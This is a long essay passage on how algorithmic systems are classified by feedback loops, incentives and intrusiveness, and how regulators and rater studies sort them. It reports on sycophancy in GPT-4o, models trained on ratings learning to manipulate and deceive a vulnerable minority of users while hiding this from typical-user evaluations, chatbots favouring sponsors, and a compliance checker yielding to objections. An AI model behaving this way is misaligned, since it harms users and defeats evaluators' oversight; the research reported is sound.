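OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

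The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI wanted a better measure of what users need, as an operator would if its proxy were wrong. It doesn't show what the company would do about milder flattery that users enjoy and keep paying for.

A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether a user liked the facts, the tone or being agreed with. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 generative AI products that ask for feedback and found that the feedback tools were often hard to find and used unclear terms. Users who leave ratings may therefore differ from those who don't.

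Training on ratings can have worse effects than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. An evaluation based on typical users could easily miss the manipulation. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

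### What sycophancy does to people

Sycophancy continued after OpenAI withdrew its update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models on requests for advice. The models endorsed the person's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including in cases that involved deception or manipulation.

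The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

This combination makes ratings a particularly bad proxy, because people preferred the replies that did them a disservice. The potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues doesn't quite fit, because their guest knows, at least on reflection, that eating the chips was a mistake. Someone whose chatbot sides with them in an argument may never find out that another reply would have been better. The reply also affects the other person in the argument, who didn't use the chatbot.

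In the five-loop classification, this involves two loops. The first is an ML model loop, because users' ratings train the next model and users can rate only the replies the chatbot gave them. The second is an individual loop, because the replies change what users believe and do. If people who have grown used to agreement give lower ratings to frank replies, each loop strengthens the other. The experiments were too short to test whether this happens.

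### Beliefs that go round the loop

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested a feedback loop that runs through people's judgements in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in December 2024. In one experiment, people briefly saw a set of 12 faces and said whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. They answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, a slight bias. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the network's answers then became more likely to answer "more sad".

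The network amplified the bias because leaning towards the more common answer helped it predict noisy data. The bias didn't grow like this when people saw other people's answers instead. Part of the difference arose because participants gave more weight to answers they believed came from a machine. They also underestimated how much the AI had influenced them.

The same kind of loop can improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, participants given an accurate AI became more accurate. The experiments used simple tasks and went from people to AI and back only once, so they don't show where the loop would settle after many rounds. A chatbot could have a stronger effect, because it gives reasons as well as answers, or a weaker one, because people have firmer opinions about politics or their friends than about unfamiliar faces.

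### Models trained on the output of models

Feedback can also bypass people's beliefs. Chatbots write a growing amount of the text on the web, which companies use to train new models. Training on the output of earlier models can cause *model collapse*, a loss of quality and variety.

The simplest version uses a bell curve. Suppose a model estimates the average and variance of some real data, then generates $n$ new numbers from its estimate. The next model learns only from those numbers, and so on. If each model measures variance as the average squared distance from its own sample's mean, the expected variance after $g$ generations is:

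$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_g^2\big] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{g} \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 numbers in each generation, the expected variance falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations. Unusual values disappear first, because a small sample often contains none of them and the next model can't learn values missing from its training data. In language, these could be rare words, minority dialects or little-known facts.

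Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed a similar effect with a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained each generation of the model on text from the one before, and the text got worse until a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

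That condition matters a great deal. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared *replacing* the old data in each generation with *adding* the new data to it. For linear regression, a simple kind of prediction, they could calculate the error exactly. If $E_1$ is the first model's error, the error of the $n$th model is:

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1 \qquad\qquad E_n^{\text{add}} \le \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) E_1 < 1.65\,E_1$$

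Replacing the data makes the error ten times as large after ten generations. If new data is added to the old instead, the error never doubles, no matter how many generations follow. The team found the same pattern in experiments with language and image models.

The web is closer to the second case, because old human writing mostly stays online when new AI text appears, so a total collapse seems unlikely as long as companies keep their older data. But old data doesn't cover new events. If AI answers reduce what publishers earn and publishers report less, models could become outdated without collapsing in the mathematical sense.

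### Subscriptions and advertisements

How a company makes money from a chatbot affects whether it gains from longer conversations. If each reply costs the company 1 cent to generate, 100 more replies to a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee cost it $1. The same replies to a free user who sees ads worth 3 cents per reply earn it $2 after that cost. A company that funds its chatbot with ads therefore has the same reason to prolong conversations as one that runs an ad-funded feed, while a company that charges a subscription has a reason to solve the user's problem quickly.

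Subscriptions don't remove the conflict completely. Companies still need subscribers to renew, and the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Companies also use free versions to attract future subscribers, so they may value heavy use even when it costs them money.

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans who used the free version or a cheap subscription. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the replies and not let them influence what the model wrote. Anthropic said the same month that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of ads. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that ChatGPT is still the largest standalone AI website but is losing its share of visits to Gemini, Claude and others. This competition could restrain advertising,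 because users who dislike it can switch. It could also make companies more anxious to please users, including through flattery.

A label solves only part of the problem if the reply itself favours a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues gave models tasks in which one recommendation would benefit the company and another would benefit the user. Most of the models favoured the company in at least some of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a sponsored product in 83% of cases, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

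Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test. The test doesn't show that any company has told its chatbot to act this way, but it does show how little would stop one from doing so. When a search engine sells its top position, anyone can see the advertisement, but a sponsored sentence in a chatbot's reply looks the same as an unsponsored one. Brin and Page worried about this kind of undetectable bias in 1998.

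### What memory adds

Most searches once had little effect on a person's next search. Chatbots can now store facts about a user and use them in later conversations, and people tell chatbots things they wouldn't type into a search box. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

Memory increases three of the four parts of intrusiveness. Collection increases because the operator keeps more information for longer. Inference increases because the model can combine a question about sleep in March with one about debt in June, and steering increases because the model can then fit its advice to what is likely to persuade that user. The fourth part, interruption, need not change. Memory may also make sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen this in some cases but had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in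 general.

Search is gaining the same abilities. Google lets people connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, and planned to add their calendars. Users choose whether to connect them, and doing so can help someone who has forgotten the date of a flight. But the friends and doctors who wrote some of the emails don't get to choose. In terms of contextual integrity, a message sent for one purpose can now flow into answers for another. Gmail's spam filter processes the same messages, but only to classify them as spam or not.

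### Do agents need a new axis?

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as booking a table, instead of only giving an answer. In its May 2026 announcement, Google described agents that search the web in the background all day and alert a user when they find something, such as a suitable apartment. Google also planned to have Search call businesses, such as pet groomers, on a user's behalf.

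The existing axes cover much of this. If thousands of renters use agents to watch the same listings, landlords may get many applications within minutes and change how they advertise, which is exogenous feedback. When a renter's agent negotiates with a landlord's agent, the two form a hidden loop like the one between two firms' trading models. The incentive question is also familiar, since an agent that books hotels could favour those that pay its operator. A groomer who answers a phone call from an agent is a subject of the system but not a user.

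The old scale for steering measures how much people's choices change when the system's output changes. An agent that buys things without asking gets the highest possible score, because its output is the choice. An agent that can spend $10 on a cinema ticket therefore gets the same score as one that can sign a year's lease, although a mistake by the second would be far worse.

A separate facet for *authority* would record which actions a system can take without a person's approval, how much it can spend or change, and how easily someone can undo the result. It would distinguish systems that are the same on the other axes. For example, two agents could have the same data, operator and feedback loops, but only one might have to ask before each purchase.

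This facet would also be useful for systems that nobody calls agents. Gmail's filter moves messages without asking, but a user can quickly move back any that land in the wrong folder. The hospital screening tool had two levels of authority, since it selected the highest-scoring patients automatically and left the next group for doctors to consider.

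## How do laws, public bodies and governance scholars sort the same systems?

Several existing classifications sort systems by whether they can act without a person's approval. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses this as one of three criteria in *Algorithmic regulation* (2018). She defines *algorithmic regulation* as using software to manage risk or change behaviour by continually collecting data and adjusting the system towards a goal set in advance. Both companies and governments can regulate people in this sense.

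Yeung's taxonomy follows the stages of a control system. A thermostat has a target temperature, a thermometer and a switch for the furnace. Algorithmic regulation likewise needs a standard, a way to monitor people and a way to act on what it finds, and Yeung identifies two options for each. The standard can be fixed or adaptive. Monitoring can use historic data about what people did or predictions of what they will do. The system can then act automatically or recommend an action to a person. This gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ forms, shown here with examples that aren't Yeung's:

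| Standard | Monitoring | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Historic data | Automatic | A speed camera system that issues fines |
| Fixed | Historic data | Recommendation | Software that shows an auditor any expense claim above a limit |
| Fixed | Prediction | Automatic | A bank's system that blocks payments likely to be fraudulent |
| Fixed | Prediction | Recommendation | PredPol's policing software |
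| Adaptive | Historic data | Automatic | A delivery app that suspends couriers who are slower than the current average |
| Adaptive | Historic data | Recommendation | The same app, if a manager decides whom to suspend |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Automatic | Gmail's spam filter |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Recommendation | YouTube's recommender |

PredPol goes in the fourth row because the law against burglary stays the same, the software predicts where burglaries will happen, and officers decide whether to go there. But if the "standard" is the level of predicted crime that puts a square on the patrol list, it can change every day, and PredPol belongs in the last row with YouTube.

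Feedback is part of Yeung's definition, so all eight forms in the taxonomy have it. The taxonomy therefore can't distinguish a runaway loop from one that settles, or a loop through one viewer from a loop through everybody.

Later researchers found cases that fall between the forms. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, discuss work by Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede on security systems that flag airline passengers for extra checks. The flag looks like a recommendation because a human officer carries out the check, but being singled out is already unpleasant for the passenger, whatever the officer decides. Bellanova and de Goede also point out that security agencies often don't have a clear goal in advance, which Yeung's definition requires.

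### How Uber influences its drivers

In *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation*, Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht kept Yeung's three stages but subdivided them. They call the stages *representation* (how a system describes people as data), *direction* (which behaviour it favours) and *intervention* (how it gets people to behave that way). They tested the framework on Uber's driver app.

The app represents drivers partly through customers' ratings and directs them partly through the rewards it sets. It also intervenes, for example by suggesting routes without telling drivers why it chose them, according to an earlier version of the framework in *Critical Issues in Science, Technology and Society Studies* (2018). When a driver is about to log off, the app may send a message about the money they would "lose" by stopping. This uses *loss aversion*, people's tendency to mind a loss more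 than they enjoy an equal gain.

In Yeung's taxonomy, the log-off message would probably count as a recommendation, as would a note to an auditor. The extended framework can show that Uber designed the message to influence a driver who wanted to go home, which is the part of intrusiveness called steering.

Uber says its drivers are autonomous. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Control and coordination through algorithms* (2020) accepts that drivers gain some flexibility over when and where they work, but disputes Uber's description of itself as a neutral mediator. Ulbricht and Yeung explain that Uber can measure compliance closely, and that drivers who don't comply risk losing access to the app.

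Drivers have also found ways to influence the app. The University of Warwick reports on research that combined interviews in New York and London with 1,012 posts from a drivers' website. The research found that drivers agreed to log off together until the app registered a shortage and raised fares. This adversarial feedback loop would be easy to miss in a framework whose three components all describe what the app does to drivers.

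### Automation and transparency

Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019), in *Algorithmic governance*, proposed a simpler scheme to help policymakers judge systems. They chose transparency because people can't challenge a system they can't examine, and automation because it affects whether a human decision-maker is accountable:

| | A person makes or approves the decision | The system decides automatically |
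|---|---|---|
| High transparency | Autonomy-friendly | Licensed |
| Low transparency | Trust-based | Out of control |

A system can fall into different categories for different groups. The police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia developed their own crime prediction software. It is autonomy-friendly for the police, who can examine it, but trust-based for the public, who can't. If officers feel unable to overrule the software, it may in practice belong in the right-hand column.

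YouTube's copyright system, ContentID, is also hard to classify. It compares uploaded videos with registered works and can block matches without routine human review. YouTube publishes a database of the registered works, but critics say the company is too secretive about appeals. Katzenbach and Ulbricht conclude that platforms' moderation systems still lack meaningful transparency, despite some improvement.

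Gmail's spam filter would count as "out of control" under this scheme, because it acts automatically and Google doesn't publish the model. The scheme has no criterion for how much harm a mistake does or how easily someone can reverse it.

### Describing systems and scoring them

Public bodies need classifications for practical jobs, such as keeping a register of the systems they use. The OECD (2022), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a framework for describing AI systems along five dimensions:

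| Dimension | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| People and planet | Users, other people affected, and whether using the system is optional |
| Economic context | Sector, business model, and how critical the system is |
| Data and input | Where the data comes from and how the operator collects it |
| AI model | How engineers built the model and what it optimises |
| Task and output | What the system does and how autonomously it acts |

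The framework covers much of what an analysis of incentives needs, because it separates users from other affected people and records the business model. But a regulator who knows that a feed earns money from advertising would still have to compare the parties' interests to find out whether the operator gains when users lose. The framework also doesn't combine its answers into a risk level.

The OECD also distinguishes AI "in the lab" from AI "in the field", where a system can keep changing after deployment. The economic context usually applies to a system in use, because the same model could rank films for a streaming company or job applicants for an employer.

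New York City's typology has six facets: stakeholders, purpose, computation, infrastructure, distribution and autonomy. The current version, 1.2, is dated December 31, 2025. The form city agencies use to report their algorithmic tools has included the computation and purpose facets since October 2024. The typology itself doesn't regulate which systems agencies may use.

New York City expects the typology to make it easier to detect "purpose drift", when an agency starts using a system for something nobody approved. The typology also records the types of data each system takes in and puts out, so engineers can tell whether one system's output could become another's input. The city wants this partly to trace privacy risks. None of the six facets is about feedback or incentives as such, but the same records could help find hidden feedback loops between agencies.

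Canada goes further and attaches duties to a score. Its federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire, before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. Some questions add points for risk, for example if the system uses personal information or its effects are hard to reverse. Others give credit for precautions, such as consulting experts and testing for bias. The percentage of possible risk points determines the level:

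| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Likely to be reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual |

If a department earns at least 80% of the possible points for precautions, the tool deducts 15% from the project's risk score. This deduction would move a project that scores 55% from Level III to Level II. The system could then decide alone, because a person must make the final decision only at Levels III and IV.

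A score makes it clear what a department has to do, but it also lets good paperwork offset a serious risk. Consulting experts, for example, doesn't make a wrongly refused benefit easier to reverse. The department also answers the questions about its own project, so it has a reason to choose answers that keep the score below a threshold.

### The EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts systems mainly by their use and how much harm that use could do. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires disclosure of AI use for some others. It sets few requirements for most remaining systems, though it has separate rules for general-purpose models.

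Article 5 bans several practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, emotion recognition at work or school except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime. It also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

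Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk class. One covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* explains that the AI must be a safety component or itself a regulated product, and that the product must need an independent assessment. The other covers uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, education and parts of law enforcement. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption.

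Article 50 requires transparency. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are deepfakes. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so the Act's classes overlap.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before many of the requirements were due to apply.

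| Rules | Date they apply from | In force on December 5, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | February 2, 2025 | Yes |
| New bans on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Openness duties in Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Marking duty for generators already on sale before August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
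| High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2, 2026) | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 (previously August 2, 2027) | No |

National authorities gained enforcement powers on August 2, but Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement can start only once each country has set up its authority. The law firm Cobalt adds that the European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50.

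### The rule on feedback loops

Unusually, the AI Act has a rule that explicitly names feedback loops. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Developers must do all they can to stop biased outputs from affecting the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

A lender, for example, could approve a few applicants it would normally reject, as in the remedy for representation bias. Article 15(4) doesn't prescribe this or any other method, or define how weak a feedback loop has to be. The delayed standards are supposed to explain how developers can comply.

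The rule leaves out many of the loops in the five-loop classification. A credit model that never changes can still have a feature loop, because its decisions affect applicants' credit records. The rule doesn't cover this loop, because the model has stopped learning. The rule also targets *biased* outputs, so it may not cover a loop that harms everyone equally, such as a forecast that leads almost all borrowers to default.

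Other parts of the Act fill some of these gaps. Article 10 requires developers to check training data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. This requirement would cover a model that engineers retrain once a year. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors from interaction with people or other systems, which could include errors from a hidden loop between two companies' models.

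Software like PredPol, the system with the best-studied feedback loop, probably isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems in Annex III. The list's policing entries cover tools that assess individual people, such as by estimating their risk of offending, while PredPol predicted where crime would happen. In that case, Article 15(4) wouldn't apply to it, however strong its feedback loop was.

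The high-risk requirements also won't apply to a system that was on sale before the new dates unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030. A company could launch hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to new customers for years. If the software keeps learning, its effects could change a lot in that time, so it will matter whether regulators treat learning as a design change.

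The 2026 amendment also added a small faceted typology to record which systems each independent assessor is competent to check. It combines codes for the type of product or biometric use with codes for the technology. One technology code is for systems that "learn from their environment", and another covers emerging technologies, including agents. The codes help match a system with an expert, but they don't indicate what kind of feedback loop the system has.

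### A hiring tool and a recommender

Suppose an employer uses software that ranks job applicants by predicted performance. A recruiter interviews the top 20, and the software keeps learning from how the people hired turn out. Compare it with YouTube's recommender:

| Scheme | Hiring tool | YouTube's recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Yeung | Adaptive, prediction, recommendation | Adaptive, prediction, recommendation |
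| Katzenbach and Ulbricht | Trust-based | Trust-based if the viewer counts as the decision-maker, otherwise out of control |
| OECD | Affects applicants, who may have no way to avoid it | Affects viewers, who can choose other sites, and video makers |
| New York City | Purpose: ranking applicants; the recruiter has the final say | Purpose: choosing videos; the viewer has the final say |
| Canada | Scored only if a federal body uses it | Not covered |
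| EU AI Act | High-risk from December 2027 | Not on the high-risk list |

Yeung's taxonomy gives the two systems the same form, although one can leave people without a job and the other mostly affects what they watch. The EU puts them in different classes because of this difference, but its classes don't reflect that both have an ML model loop.

The hiring tool's classification also depends on what the recruiter does. If nobody looks below the top 20, the software has in effect rejected everyone else automatically. That moves it to a different form in Yeung's taxonomy and makes it "out of control" for Katzenbach and Ulbricht. It stays high-risk under the EU's rules either way, because it profiles applicants. If the company added a chatbot to conduct interviews, Article 50 would already require it to make clear that the interviewer is an AI. Software that judged candidates' emotions from their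 faces would probably break the ban in Article 5.

In Europe, YouTube's recommender falls under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create for society, reduce them and pay for independent audits. The 2026 amendment makes these assessments the starting point for checking any AI built into such a platform. Article 5, which bans manipulation that does significant harm, could still apply, but a feed that simply maximises viewing time would be hard to fit within that ban. A European regulator therefore has to use a law about platforms to examine YouTube's feedback loop, but can use Article 15(4) to examine the hiring tool's.

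### Why regulators sort by use and severity

Regulators have good reasons to classify systems by use. A developer needs to know its duties before launch, when it can describe a system's purpose but can't yet observe its effects. Few companies could predict whether retraining will converge, and a law that depended on this would be hard to enforce. Classification by use also fits existing institutions, since medical regulators already understand medical devices.

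The hospital screening tool can do severe harm without a feedback loop, while a computer game with a strong loop can be harmless. Ulbricht and Yeung describe the principle of risk-based regulation as protecting people in proportion to the severity, scale and magnitude of the risk. By that principle, a regulator with a limited budget would be right to check the hospital tool before the game.

The EU's original proposal has been called a "fairly blunt" way to divide systems by risk. A list of uses includes both simple and complex hiring tools but can leave out place-based policing. It also relies heavily on the developer's declared purpose. Under the 2026 amendment, for example, AI counts as a safety component only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

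Judging severity one person at a time can also miss small harms to many people. If a feed led 100 million people to spend ten minutes a day on videos they regretted, they would together lose almost 17 million hours a day, though the harm to each viewer would be small. The Digital Services Act can address such harms better than a list of high-risk uses because it covers a platform's effects on society.

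Use and severity are therefore a reasonable way to decide which systems need checking first. Regulators would still need to ask about loops and incentives to know what to check, and they could do so without adding new legal classes. An employer could report how often its hiring software retrains and whether it ever learns about rejected applicants. The existing schemes collect only some of this information:

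| Scheme | Feedback | Incentives | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung | Part of the definition, but doesn't separate types of loop | Asks for the system's goal, not who gains from it | Prediction and automatic action |
| Eyert and colleagues | No separate component | Which behaviour the system favours | Data about people, and how the system influences them |
| Katzenbach and Ulbricht | No | No | Automation only |
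| OECD | Change after deployment | Business model and people affected | Data collection, choice and autonomy |
| Canada | No separate score | Why the department wants to automate | Personal information and effects on rights |
| New York City | No separate facet | Stakeholders and purpose, but not who gains | Types of data and autonomy |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems that keep learning | No general test | Bans on some manipulation and biometric uses |

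## Do different people put the same system in the same class?

A classification is *reliable* if different people put the same system in the same class, and *valid* if that class is the right one. Regulators need both. If an employer and an inspector disagree about whether hiring software is high-risk, the employer can't be sure of its duties, and if they agree on the wrong class, the mistake may go unnoticed.

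Reliability is easier to test than validity, because researchers only have to give several people the same systems and compare their answers. To test validity, they also need to know the right answers. Often the best they have is the opinion of experts, who may disagree with each other.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

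$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each class. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 systems has a feedback loop:

| | Loops seem common | Loops seem rare |
|---|---|---|
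| Both raters see a loop | 40 | 0 |
| Neither sees a loop | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first rater sees a loop | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater sees a loop | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement, $p_o$ | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance, $p_e$ | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

The raters agree on 80 systems in each column. But in the right-hand column, they never both find a loop in the same system, and they agree only because both usually answer "no".

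One category can have higher raw agreement than another but a lower kappa. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), two researchers read companies' annual reports and agreed on 95.5% of cases for reputational risks, with a kappa of 0.75, and on 93% for societal risks, with a kappa of 0.82.

Kappa can also understate how well raters agree when one answer is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), only 11.8% of the answers to one yes-or-no question were "yes", and kappa was 0.411. Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846 for the same answers. Raw agreement is therefore worth looking at as well as kappa.

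*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two raters. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that also works with rating scales and with different raters for different cases.

### The Georgetown experiments

The largest of these tests of AI classifications comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes two survey experiments in which 361 people made 1,831 classifications. The participants were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each learned one of four frameworks and used it to classify three to five systems from short descriptions. The systems included a missile defence system, a credit-scoring tool and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go.

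Frameworks A, B and C covered a system's autonomy and its impact. Framework D, an early version of the OECD's scheme, covered nine characteristics. Aiken counted an answer as consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level, and as accurate if at least 65% chose the level that experts had chosen.

| Framework | Levels of autonomy | Consistent and accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A, without a summary table | High, medium, low, none | Under 22% |
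| A, with a summary table | High, medium, low, none | Between 22% and 44% |
| B | Significant, some, minimal | Under 44% |
| C | Action, decision, perception | 44% |
| D | High, medium, low, none | 48% |

The 22% limit follows from a comparison in *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken and Dunn's interactive guide to the results, which reports that the rates for C and D were more than double the rate for A without a summary. People did significantly better when they could look at a summary table of what each level meant.

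The frameworks' rates aren't fully comparable, because Aiken tested A on 15 systems, B and C on eight, and D on seven. D's lead also comes from its additional questions. On autonomy and impact alone, people using D were consistent 43% of the time, about the same as with C.

Impact was easier to judge than autonomy. With framework C, people agreed on the impact of five of the eight systems but on the autonomy of only two. Aiken found that people judged autonomy better with the descriptive labels "action", "decision" and "perception" than with "high", "medium" and "low". The labels may not fully explain the difference, because C also had shorter definitions than A and no "none" level. B had both of those changes but vague labels, and people judged autonomy about as consistently with B as with C.

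When people used A with its summary to judge the autonomy of a search-and-rescue system, only 28% of pairs agreed, barely more than the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among four levels. At the other extreme, 94% of pairs using B or C agreed on the impact of the missile defence system.

A classification can be consistent without being accurate. Of the people who used framework D, 76% gave medium autonomy to a system that predicts harmful drug interactions, but the experts had chosen low. The experts disagreed with each other about some systems, so Aiken considers accuracy a weaker measure than consistency.

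People's answers may also have reflected a technology's reputation. One tool only scored the quality of face photographs to help developers of facial recognition. Yet 64% of people thought it posed a fundamental risk to human rights, perhaps because they had heard about facial recognition in the news.

People who said they were familiar with AI were no more accurate than others. Eleven US government employees matched the experts on 58% of their answers, compared with 52% for the online participants, but eleven people are too few to show whether the difference is real.

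### Company staff and the EU's classes

People who classify systems for their employer know much more about them than a survey participant does. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the EU AI Act's rules into an online questionnaire, which 78 employees of a large international company used to assign AI systems to the Act's risk classes. The researchers watched 11 of them use it on their own projects, and the other 67 used it alone.

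Several of the Act's terms confused people, including "AI system". "Safety component" was particularly difficult, because the Act defines it differently from the EU's law on machinery. An engineer who knew the machinery law could therefore choose the wrong class. People also struggled to tell whether any of 20 other EU laws required an independent assessment of their product. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 had trouble with particular questions, and nine of them named this one.

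Other mistakes came from the wording of the ban on certain practices. The questionnaire asked what a system was *intended* to do, but several people thought about how someone might misuse it. People also found it hard to classify a system that had many functions or was still in development.

People opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other help. They rated access to an expert as the most helpful kind of support, but only 9% clicked to get an expert's contact details. Links to the legal text were the least useful. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples with reasons for each step.

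Each person classified a different system, so the study doesn't measure whether people agree on the same one. The researchers also didn't compare all the answers with a correct class. People's confidence is a poor substitute, since someone who misunderstands "safety component" may feel quite sure of their answer.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that software for classifying systems could give different results for the same prompt, depending on the language model behind it. One checker wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. This looks like the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. It would be especially unhelpful here because companies usually prefer the class with fewer duties.

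### Experts with the same documents

Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to classify the same two real systems. All five put a tool that ranks job applicants in the high-risk class. They split over a medical imaging tool that also estimates body characteristics from scans. Three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one couldn't tell. With only two systems, one of them chosen because its class was debatable, the study can't show how common such splits are. The experts had also seen the class that the researchers' software proposed, which may have made them agree more.

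That software searched each system's public documentation for 44 facts about the system. It failed to find 38 of them for the hiring tool and 39 for the imaging tool. The researchers had chosen systems whose documentation contained the facts that decide their legal class, so many other systems are probably harder to classify.

People with legal training also disagree. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), they scored how well technical documentation complied with the Act, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. The largest disagreement was over the documentation for a credit-scoring system, which one person scored 1 and the other two scored 5.

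### Sorting the Act's requirements

People can agree well when they all have the full text of what they are classifying. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Four raters sorted these into three groups, covering AI-specific risks, organisational processes and documents. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69, which counts as "substantial" under a common convention.

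The raters sorted requirements rather than systems, so this result doesn't show that people can reliably classify a hiring tool or a feed. Every rater could read the whole requirement, with nothing important hidden in a company's records. The raters practised on 21 of the requirements, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions until agreement was high enough. The final 87 requirements included these 21, which probably raised the measured agreement.

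Even so, agreement was lowest where the raters had to use technical judgement. Kappa was 0.73 for requirements about documents but 0.61 for those about AI-specific risks, where one pair of raters reached only 0.46. All four raters worked at the same institution and had similar backgrounds. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the raters' agreement therefore shows consistency but doesn't establish that their interpretation is correct.

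The final list of 40 risks includes self-reinforcing bias through feedback loops. The raters identified this risk in the text of Article 15, which is much easier than deciding whether a particular product has such a loop.

### Why loops and incentives are harder to rate

No published study seems to have tested whether raters agree about a system's feedback loops or incentives. The closest test was a question in framework D of the Georgetown experiments about how a model gets its abilities. One possible answer, that it learns from data and its own experience, would suggest a feedback loop. Raters answered consistently and accurately only for AlphaGo Zero, whose description mentioned that it learned by playing against itself.

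The researchers considered asking where a system's data comes from and whether it changes over time. They left these questions out partly because a short description was unlikely to contain enough information to answer them, according to notes on the test from the OECD (2021).

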